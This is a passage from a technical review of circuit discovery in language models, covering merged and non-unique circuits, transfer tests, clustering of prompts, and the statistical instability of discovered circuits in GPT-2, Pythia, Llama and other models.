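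Those seven pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three compare names with letter labels in IOI, one in each model. A fourth, in Llama, compares three-person IOI prompts with prompts containing a filler sentence. The other three compare the last position in entity binding with an earlier one.

Some of these failures are narrow. In Qwen2.5, the last-box circuit scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, and the fourth-box circuit scored 0.98. That gap of 0.06 is just above the noise margin of 0.05. The margin was calculated by resampling the test prompts, so it doesn't include the variation that would come from discovering the circuits again on new data.

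The result for names and letters in GPT-2 also depends on which name prompts researchers used to find the circuit. The circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts, which pool two name orders, scored 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. A circuit found only on name prompts with the right answer second scored 0.77, so most of the shortfall came from pooling the two orders rather than from the change from names to letters. There is still some evidence of a difference, because the letter circuit scored 0.60 on the pooled name prompts, compared with 0.73 for the circuit found on those prompts.

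### IOI circuits for individual prompts

Name order matters in GPT-2 more generally. The usual opening, "When Mary and John went to the store", puts the right answer, Mary, first, and swapping the names puts it second. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the answer-first circuit scored 0.52 on answer-second prompts, compared with 0.85 for the answer-second circuit. On answer-first prompts, the answer-second circuit scored 0.55, almost as high as the answer-first circuit's 0.59.

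*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports subtle differences between GPT-2's circuits for the two orders, which earlier studies had pooled. According to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), few researchers had tested circuits on prompts outside the format used to discover them, and those tests were often limited.

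One way to avoid averaging is to trace a circuit for every prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this for IOI with ACC++, a method that needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompts. ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer. To find why each attention head among them attends to one token from another, it splits what earlier components wrote into pieces along separate directions that the head can read. It then removes the most important pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that wrote them.

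Franco and colleagues used 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced circuits for the prompts that each model answered correctly and clustered the circuits by overlap. GPT-2's circuits formed two groups that matched the name orders. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped mainly by wording, and Gemma-2 2B's did not split cleanly by either wording or name order.

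The GPT-2 groups differ more in the inputs their heads receive than in which heads they contain. One Name Mover Head in layer 9 appears in both groups, but its inputs point in partly opposite directions. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that the Name Mover Head detects, which a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues treat these labels as suggestive. A circuit that lists only heads would miss much of this difference, and the groups became clearer when the researchers compared edges and signals as well as components.

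A separate cluster doesn't always mean a separate mechanism, though. In Pythia, Franco and colleagues compared typical circuits from two wordings, one about people "working at" a place and one about people "commuting to" it. The circuits were very similar, but in the second, one head also acted on an extra "to", perhaps because the sentence contains that word twice. Franco and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, which produces a tree of groups for any data, so the groups need a further test. They did not check whether a circuit from one group works on prompts from another. Rai and colleagues' transfer results partly provide that check for name order in GPT-2.

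### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose a change to the usual workflow, which they call data-driven circuit discovery. It divides the prompts into groups and then runs an ordinary discovery algorithm on each group. The version they tested, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every prompt, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only which edges are in it.
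3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with k-means.
4. Discover one circuit for each group.

The algorithm isn't given task labels. On mixtures of tasks, it formed seven groups in GPT-2, seven in Qwen2.5 and eleven in Llama, and every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, the circuits from IOI groups worked on IOI prompts and scored near zero on almost all sequence-completion prompts, and the reverse was true of the sequence-completion circuits. When Rai and colleagues instead grouped the prompts at random, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same, the groups mixed the tasks and each circuit worked on both. Clustering therefore separates different tasks that averaging would combine into one circuit.

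The evidence is weaker within a task. On the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, DCD-Cluster mostly separated the two variants. All of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. But different circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of the seven pairs, with a weaker pattern in a fifth. Random groups also showed a boundary between variants in two of the seven. On the other pairs, the DCD-Cluster circuits were not consistently more structured than those from random groups.

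The remedy relies on clustering, so it requires choosing the number of groups. For mixtures of tasks, Rai and colleagues used the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the prompts cluster with how tightly random points would. The result depends on the clustering algorithm, and four versions of the procedure chose 7, 8, 12 and 13 groups for the Qwen2.5 mixture. Within a single task, the gap statistic typically chose about ten groups when there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set the number of groups to the number of variants, which they knew because they had written the prompts. Someone with an ordinary dataset would not know this number, and they describe choosing it automatically as an open problem.

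A clean split between prompts can also be functionally unimportant. In Llama, DCD-Cluster perfectly separated symbolic sums, such as "10 + 50 =", from verbal sums, which were asked in words. The circuits found separately for the two formats had an overlap of only 0.35, yet they were almost interchangeable. On symbolic sums, the verbal circuit scored 0.90 and the symbolic circuit 0.93. On verbal sums, the symbolic circuit scored 1.00 and the verbal circuit 0.97. Differences in format can evidently produce different attribution patterns without requiring different circuits.

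Rai and colleagues treat each cluster as a hypothesis that its prompts rely on similar computation, without claiming that the clusters are mechanisms. The hypothesis is to be tested by checking whether the cluster's circuit works on those prompts and not on others. This caution seems right, because random groups often did as well as the clusters within a task.

### How far the comparison with the resolution limit goes

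Merging mechanisms into one circuit can raise faithfulness, just as merging modules can raise modularity. In Llama, the arithmetic circuit has an average faithfulness of 0.38 across the arithmetic and entity-binding tests, the entity-binding circuit 0.36, and the mixed circuit 0.81. By this measure, the mixed circuit is the best single circuit for the mixed data, and a better search algorithm would not change that.

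But the resolution limit has a formula that depends on the size of the whole network, and no one has proven a similar size threshold for circuits. In the four-edge example, an analyst with an 80% target would miss a mechanism that handled a fifth of the prompts or fewer. That limit comes from the target and the choice of prompts, so adding a million unrelated edges to the model would not change it.

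Modularity can also return two groups, though it sometimes returns one, whereas the usual circuit search can't return two. Changing the faithfulness score would therefore not be enough, and the analyst has to divide the prompts or look at them individually. A simple check is to take a circuit too small to be fully faithful and compare its scores across prompts. In the example, a circuit of only *a* and *b* scores 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half if the model has two mechanisms, but 0.5 on every prompt if it has one.

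## Several different circuits for one behaviour

Researchers can find several different circuits for a single behaviour. Community detection has a similar problem, called degeneracy, where many partitions of a network have nearly the same score. Which circuit a search returns hardly matters if the circuits differ only in small details, but calling any one of them "the" mechanism is misleading if they have almost nothing in common.

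Researchers usually assume that each function of a language model has one internal mechanism, or nearly so. Chen and colleagues call this the functional anisotropy hypothesis and argue that it is false. They found very different circuits for the same task, but it is less clear that the model uses all of them.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR without error.

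Next they looked for interpretations of each circuit. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to every neuron so that the gates' outputs match the neurons' activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they copied those neurons' activations from a run on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

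The explanations disagree less than these totals suggest. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that circuits cannot be unique unless they have to be minimal, because adding an idle part to a working circuit gives another working circuit. Some interpretations also differ only in the cutoff they use to read activations as 0 or 1. In another XOR network of the same size, one circuit had 24 interpretations. Half of them treat the first neuron as NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and the second as NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0), and the other half swap the two gates. Both neurons are most active when neither input is on, less active with one, and least active with two. The same activations therefore match NAND with a low cutoff and NOR with a high one.

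Still, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation left more than one. The number of explanations also grew quickly with the size of the network. The median network had 38 circuit interpretations with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. The median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks with no valid explanation, but they are also undercounts, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

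By contrast, the number of explanations fell as the researchers trained networks on up to four logic gates at once, and did not change significantly with more gates. They had expected a fall because a network with more tasks has less capacity for each one. A language model is much larger than these networks but also has far more tasks, so the toy results don't indicate how many explanations to expect for its behaviour.

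Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, but they think anyone who believes it disappears should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 error-free circuits in its last few layers alone. Combining any of these with all of the earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many. In pre-trained language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative sets of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

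### Searching for circuits that do not overlap

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of GPT-2, so Chen and colleagues search for different ones on purpose. They run DiscoGP, the mask-training method, to find a first circuit. They then run it again with an extra term that penalises the edges it has already used:

$$\text{loss} = F + \alpha S + \beta K + \lambda O, \qquad O = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

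The first three terms are DiscoGP's usual ones for fidelity, sparsity and completeness. In the new term, *R* is the set of edges already used, |*E*| is the number of edges in the model, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability that the new mask keeps edge *e*. The weight λ sets how strongly the search avoids edges in *R*. In the min(1, *a* + *b*) example, a large enough λ would make the second run return whichever part the first left out.

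On IOI, this produced two circuits for GPT-2 small, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Both chose the right name on every prompt with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. On a Python documentation task and several tests of grammatical agreement, pairs of circuits overlapped by 4% to 11%, and each circuit was at least 91% accurate.

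The penalty isn't needed to get different circuits. Two DiscoGP runs that differed only in their random seed both reached 100% accuracy on IOI, with an overlap of 18.5%. ACDC has no random seed, but Chen and colleagues could change its result by changing the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The table compares the IOI circuits from repeated runs of each method:

| Method | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Average accuracy |
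|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, 20 random seeds | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty, 20 runs | 929 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.59% |
| ACDC, different orders, resample ablation | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| ACDC, different orders, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

With resample ablation, about half of a typical ACDC circuit appeared whatever the order. With zero ablation, only about a seventh did.

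The search keeps returning to the same part of the model, even when it is penalised for doing so. All 20 circuits share 11 edges, while 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none. Random circuits would also use about 14,000 different edges in total, roughly twice as many as these circuits use. Chen and colleagues take the 11 shared edges as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a common core, but adding runs can only shrink the set of edges that all circuits share.

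With every edge except those 11 set to zero, the model was still more than 90% accurate on IOI. So the 20 circuits owe much of their accuracy to the same few edges, and they differ mostly in edges that add little. Overlap doesn't reflect this because it is calculated with every edge weighted equally.

The circuits also share many components. Of the nodes used by A or B, 64% are used by both, although each circuit uses so much of the model that choosing nodes at random would give an overlap of about 54%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components, rather than in which components they contain.

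### What counts as the same behaviour

The accuracy test is lenient, so more circuits can pass it than could pass a stricter test. On IOI, a circuit counts as correct if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", even if it gives a comma a much higher probability than either name.

Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with two different objectives. When the objective rewarded the circuit only for choosing correctly between the two names, the lowest overlap between any two of the resulting circuits was 0.064. When it rewarded the circuit for matching the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 0.340. For circuits of equal size, the least similar pair would share about an eighth of its edges under the first objective and about half under the second. The circuits also grew from 320 to 499 edges on average, but circuits this small would overlap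 by less than 1% by chance, so their size doesn't explain the increase. On the Python task, the same change of objective raised the lowest overlap from 0.109 to 0.344.

Chen and colleagues think the stricter objective probably makes the search keep edges that maintain the model's output in general and have little to do with the task. The circuits would then look more stable than the task mechanism really is. This may be partly right, but such edges aren't obviously irrelevant. If the aim is to explain what GPT-2 does after "John gave an apple to", a circuit that ranks the two names correctly but gets everything else wrong is a poor explanation. The stricter test removes much of the disagreement between circuits, but their overlap is still only 0.34, so they are far from unique.

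### Whether the model uses both circuits

Chen and colleagues claim that their different circuits are all present and active while the model runs normally. If A and B were independent routes to the answer, removing A should leave the model able to use B. The complement of A contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges (93%), yet it chooses the right name on only 46.2% of prompts, slightly worse than guessing. The complement of B chooses the right name on 45.8%.

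One possible reason is that B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A. These may include the few edges that account for most of the 20 circuits' performance. In that case, A and B are two versions of one mechanism with different additions. Removing only the 96 shared edges from the full model would test this.

Another possibility is that B works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Suppose four edges add +3, +3, −2 and −2 to the right name's lead (invented figures). The full model's lead is 2, so it answers correctly. Circuit A contains only the first edge and circuit B only the second. Each produces a lead of 3 by itself, so both are perfectly accurate and as small as possible, yet they share no edges. Removing either one from the full model leaves 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the model answers incorrectly. Both circuits pass all of DiscoGP's tests, but neither is enough to produce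 the right answer in the full model. The model needs both +3 edges to outweigh the two −2 edges, and a search can miss this if it deletes the −2 edges.

DiscoGP's completeness term encourages this kind of result because it rewards a circuit whose complement fails, whatever the reason. A mask with about 32,000 switches also gives training a lot of freedom to build a subnetwork that can tell two names apart, whether or not the model normally does it that way.

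This problem differs from the redundancy that researchers had already found in language models, such as GPT-2's backup heads for IOI. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar redundancy in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer makes another increase its effect. This is surprising because such ablation never happens to a model in normal use, so protection against it seems to waste parameters.

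*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this kind of compensation for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. It compared each head's direct effect on the output with how much the output changed after resample ablation of that head. For many heads in later layers, the change was smaller than the direct effect, so other components must have made up for part of the loss. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating these heads still had a small but noticeable effect.

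There are therefore at least three reasons why two circuits might each perform a task alone, and removing one of them from the full model helps to tell these apart:

| Relation between A and B | B in the intact model | After removing only A |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel routes | Produces the behaviour alongside A | The behaviour survives, and B contributes about as much as before |
| Main route and backup | Contributes little | The behaviour survives at least partly, and B contributes more |
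| Circuits that work only in isolation | Its parts are active but cannot produce the behaviour alone | The behaviour may fail, although B's edges are still there |

Chen and colleagues present their circuits as parallel routes, but the complements fail, which fits circuits that work only in isolation or share a core better than it fits independent routes. Parallel routes may well exist elsewhere. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work on Llama-2 7B that found several pathways writing the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning.

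### The three-edge circuit

Someone who accepts that circuits differ might still expect them to share a small, indispensable core. Chen and colleagues looked for one by searching the 11 shared edges for the smallest set that could still do the task. They found a circuit of three edges that was 86.7% accurate on IOI by itself:

1. from the input to the first MLP block
2. from that MLP block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10
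3. from that head to the output

The list of edges suggests how such a small circuit could work. A head's value input determines what it writes, while its query and key inputs determine which tokens it attends to. The circuit includes only the value input. With the other two set to zero, the head cannot distinguish between tokens and should attend to all of them equally. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one of the two that lower the right answer's score, because it lowers the score of the name it attends to. If it attends equally to every token, it lowers "John" more than "Mary" because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score.

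If this is correct, the three-edge circuit finds the answer by counting names. In the intact model, the head instead attends mainly to "Mary" and pushes the model away from the right answer. The circuit would then be a clear case of a mechanism that exists only because the search disabled the rest of the model. Looking at the head's attention pattern inside the circuit would settle the question.

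Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model, one or more at a time:

| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude from the single removals that none of the edges is indispensable, but they do not explain why removing two is so destructive. This is puzzling because the three edges form a chain, so removing any one of them already breaks it. Removing another should make little difference unless the edges also matter in some other way. The fall in accuracy to 31% is also strange. A model that had only lost the information would be right about half the time. This one prefers the wrong name on more than two thirds of the prompts, so something in it must be promoting that name.

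Unless they can be explained, these figures are weak evidence about how GPT-2 works. Taken at face value, they count against the idea that the task is spread across many interchangeable circuits, because removing two of about 32,000 edges is enough to ruin performance. They show that the model needs the group of edges as a whole but no single edge in it.

When Chen and colleagues barred all three edges, DiscoGP could not find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by name order and searched for a separate circuit for each order. They conclude that this core of edges looks indispensable only because IOI combines two tasks.

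However, separating the prompts makes the task much easier, because the right name always comes first in one group and second in the other. A circuit can score 100% on the first group by always choosing the first name, without detecting which name is repeated. The new circuits may therefore avoid the core by solving a simpler problem. Testing each circuit on the other name order would show whether it relies on position in this way.

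### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for what they call the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, which holds that a task generally has many faithful circuits with little overlap. Their main theorem begins with two sets of edges, *A* and *B*, that have little overlap and make nearly the same contribution to the output on every prompt *x*:

$$\max_x \left\| \sum_{e \in A} J_e(x) - \sum_{e \in B} J_e(x) \right\|_\infty \le \delta$$

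Here $J_e(x)$ is a linear estimate of how much edge *e* contributes to each logit, and the double bars denote the largest difference for any logit. The theorem also assumes that each circuit's logits are within δ of the full model's, and that the full model's top token leads every other token by at least γ, where γ > 2δ. In a circuit, the top token can lose at most δ and a rival can gain at most δ, so the top token stays ahead and both circuits make the same predictions as the full model.

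The theorem proves that two such circuits would both be faithful, but it assumes that they exist. Their faithfulness follows mostly from their closeness to the full model, which would make any single circuit faithful without a second one to compare it with.

The proof tries to fill the gap by counting. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must produce nearly the same output. The number of distinguishable outputs is at most

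$$\left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D$$

where *s* is the number of edges in a circuit, *B* is the largest contribution an edge can make to any logit, and *D* is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of logits under study. The number in brackets is always at least 2, so this limit is never below $2^D$. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge per head or MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits. The argument can therefore guarantee a match only if *D* is below 156. With two names per prompt, that means fewer than 78 prompts. If the circuits have to match on GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it cannot guarantee a match on even one prompt.

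Even a guaranteed match would only make the two circuits similar to each other, and both could be far from the full model. The linear estimate would also have to stay accurate with about 96% of the edges set to zero. The argument for many different circuits therefore depends on the experiments.

### Small sets of edges that a behaviour needs

Some evidence suggests that larger models also have a necessary core. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between words for people and words for things. A model should favour words like "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the" and words like "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the". They compared the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people with that of more than 400 other nouns, so a circuit could not succeed by getting just one pair of words right.

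They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 had between 1,342 and 16,806 edges, after the researchers merged parallel edges between the same two components. But removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges from the full model was enough to destroy the behaviour. They used resample ablation and measured how much of the original preference remained on a scale where 1 is the intact model:

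| Model | After removing the top 20 edges | After removing the most damaging other set of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 |

The other sets came from edges ranked 21 to 200 and included 100 random samples and nine consecutive blocks of 20 edges. The comparison was therefore with other important edges rather than arbitrary ones.

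Punzo and colleagues then searched for a backup circuit. After removing the top 20 edges, they ran EAP-IG again on what was left, and the best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.056 or less in every model. When they removed the whole original circuit, no new circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.001.

These results are hard to reconcile with several complete and independent routes, because removing one would leave the others working, but they are compatible with several circuits that share a bottleneck. The edge from the input to the first MLP block is among the most important in all four models. The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the verb, so if the top edges carry most of the information about the verb into the model, removing them will disable every later route. An edge this close to the input probably serves many other behaviours. Punzo and colleagues compared the effects of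 different edges on animacy but did not test the same edges on other tasks, so their core is necessary for animacy but may not be specific to it.

The failure to find a backup is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the GPT-2 results showed that a complement can fail as a whole and still contain a circuit that works in isolation. EAP-IG ranks edges by their estimated effects and doesn't test different combinations, so it could easily miss such a circuit. Training a mask with an overlap penalty on the animacy task would be a more demanding test.

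Repeated runs of EAP-IG on different samples of prompts gave animacy circuits with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0, much higher than DiscoGP's 18.5% for two seeds on IOI. This doesn't show that the animacy circuits are unique, because a method that always breaks ties the same way will look stable even if there are many good alternatives, as a community detection algorithm can. Punzo and colleagues warn against treating their circuits as unique or complete, and note that a backup might appear with a different objective, different data or a much larger set of edges.

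### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues set out two positions on multiple explanations of the same behaviour. The pragmatic position is that an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the model, even if it isn't unique. Two explanations that do this equally well can both be good. Chen and colleagues take a similar view of their own results. They still consider circuits meaningful, but would describe each as one of many valid ways to perform the task.

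The pragmatic view came up earlier in a dispute over methods that intervene on directions in a model's activation space. Critics argued that these interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the model normally works. Defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the explanation's purpose resolved the disagreement.

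The other position is that an explanation should give a sense of understanding, which is hard to get from several incompatible accounts of the same thing. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would help, since it makes little sense to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra node. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the model's internal states, with a causal reason for leaving any component out. They also suggest testing each explanation against several criteria instead of maximising one.

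They add that it may be impossible to find a unique explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions, so no experiment can distinguish them.

Circuits A and B make the same choices when each runs with the rest of the model switched off. A may be an independent route to the answer, or it may work only in isolation. These two possibilities have different consequences for the intact model, so an experimenter can test them by removing A, B or only the edges they share, and measuring what each circuit contributes before and after.

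Whether the pragmatic defence works therefore depends on what the circuit is for. Someone who wants a small subnetwork that can choose between two names can use either circuit. But predicting the effect of changing the full model requires knowing how the two circuits interact, which their accuracy in isolation does not show.

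## Circuits that change with the sample, the wording and the settings

Chen and colleagues found different circuits for the same task by searching for alternatives or changing the random seed. Even when researchers aren't looking for alternatives, the circuit they find can change if they sample different prompts, reword them or change a setting. Some of these changes are noise, but others may occur because the model processes some prompts differently.

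### A circuit as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate. Patching an edge *e* on one prompt *x*, using a corrupted version *x′*, has an exact effect $S(e, x, x')$. But researchers usually want the edge's average effect over all prompts of that kind. They have only *n* prompts, so they estimate it:

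$$\hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x_i')$$

Since they keep the edges with the highest estimates, the circuit depends on which prompts they happened to use.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts by patching every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt separately. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean. For edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

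Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and the circuit has room for only one. With 100 prompts and standard deviations half as large as the means, the weaker edge will rank higher in about 23% of samples, if the errors are independent. With standard deviations equal to the means, this rises to 36%, and using 1,000 prompts would lower that 36% to 13%. A circuit with many edges near the cutoff will therefore change somewhat with almost every new sample.

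More data reduces this kind of instability, but it wouldn't help to choose between two circuits that really are equally good. Méloux and colleagues note that unstable results don't prove that several valid circuits exist, though they are consistent with it.

### Which changes matter most

Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG, the version of EAP that averages gradients along a path, to find circuits for IOI, predicting a later year, and subject-verb agreement. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version.

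The researchers changed the prompts in three ways. They bootstrapped the original dataset, drawing prompts at random and allowing repeats, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased the prompts. The table shows averages over the models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

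| Change to the prompts | Overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, 100 samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The bootstrap changed the circuits most, which is odd because it is meant to imitate collecting new data. The datasets may have differed in size or variety. The errors are also not fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, and agreement circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama had errors of about 0.75.

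Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama and compared each circuit with the median one. On the task of predicting a later year, two versions of EAP-IG differed in how they combined scores across prompts and what they patched in. Their circuits had 10 and 28 edges but shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. The two circuits were about equally faithful, each with an error of about 0.2.

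The lowest overlap on IOI, 0.071, is less informative. It comes from two circuits, of nine and six edges, that share one edge. All the IOI circuits gave a different output from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their disagreement is little evidence about whether good circuits would agree.

Circuits also change with how the prompts are corrupted. In GPT-2 small, the researchers added random noise to the token embeddings and varied its strength from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap was most variable at around 0.2. The parts of a model that respond to a small change in the input may differ from those that respond to a large one, so this variation isn't simply measurement error.

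Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. The average in their experiments was well below that. But overlap gives every edge the same weight, and they acknowledge that a circuit could have a stable core even if its less important edges vary between samples.

### Reducing noise in the scores

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes some of the variation between samples to the way EAP-IG calculates its scores. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a component's activation. This gives every step along the path the same weight, even if nearly all of the change happens in one step.

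Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step:

$$\text{score}(h) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\Big|_{x_k} \cdot (h_{k+1} - h_k)$$

In an invented example, two components add separately to the output. The first rises steadily from 0 to 1 and contributes 0.8 times its activation, so its true effect is 0.8. The second stays at 0 for the first 90% of the path and then rises steadily to 1. It contributes its activation up to a cap of 0.6, so its true effect is 0.6. Its gradient is 1 until it reaches the cap, 96% of the way along the path, so its average gradient is 0.96. EAP-IG therefore scores the components 0.8 and 0.96, which ranks them in the wrong order. With small enough steps, CEAP gives the true effects, 0.8 and 0.6.

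Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's underlying score always ranks components correctly when their effects simply add up, and that EAP-IG's does not. The proof doesn't cover redundant parts. In the earlier example with an output of min(1, *a* + *b*), CEAP ties *a* and *b* at 0.5, just as EAP-IG does.

To test CEAP, researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task. They found a separate circuit for each sentence template in each set, then compared the circuits across all six pairs of sets. In two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful. So better scoring can remove some of the variation between samples.

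A single circuit's faithfulness can also vary greatly between prompts, which Wu and colleagues consider mostly harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two effects differ by only 0.2. If the full model's effect is 0.8, the same difference gives a faithfulness of 0.75 or 1.25. In their experiments, the most extreme scores usually came from prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, and the difference between the two effects tended to be smaller on those prompts.

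### Circuits for different wordings

Wu and colleagues argue that rewording a prompt changes the discovered circuit because the model itself uses different circuits for different templates. They took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in several templates, and used CEAP to find a circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They also found template-dependent circuits for IOI and for predicting a later year, and in Pythia-160M.

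This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. But they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If each dataset had a similar mixture of wordings, the averaged circuits could be similar even if the model processes each wording differently. They also left out agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues report the two distinct groups.

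The position of the noun that determines the verb may explain the two groups. In some of the agreement templates, such as "The managers said the farmer", that noun is the last word. In others, such as "The farmer from the cities", other words follow it. The model predicts the verb at the last position, so in the second kind of sentence, attention heads have to carry information about the noun to that position. If the groups follow this division, their circuits should differ.

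Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers a whole task, because people can word a task in countless ways. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* says outright that it is impossible. That claim is too strong, because many wordings could share a circuit, and the agreement templates formed only two main groups.

Most of their evidence also concerns which edges the circuits contain, rather than what the circuits can do. In one case where the difference mattered, they took a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs and patched it on a different prompt, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. They did not systematically test whether circuits for one template work on another.

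### Different circuits that do the same job

Makou and colleagues ran such transfer tests in their study of rare and common words. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target word next. The copying rule is the same for any words, so they could change how common the words were without changing the task.

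The study used four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. For each condition, the researchers drew three sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set, which gave 15 circuits per model.

Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band, as the table shows. The last two columns concern the strict core, which consists of the edges ACDC selected in all five conditions, and the edges it selected in only one. The transfer figure measures how much adding one band's own edges to the core helps on other bands. It is the average accuracy gain on the other bands divided by the gain on that band, so 100% would mean the edges help other bands just as much.

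| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy that the strict core recovers | Transfer of band-specific edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

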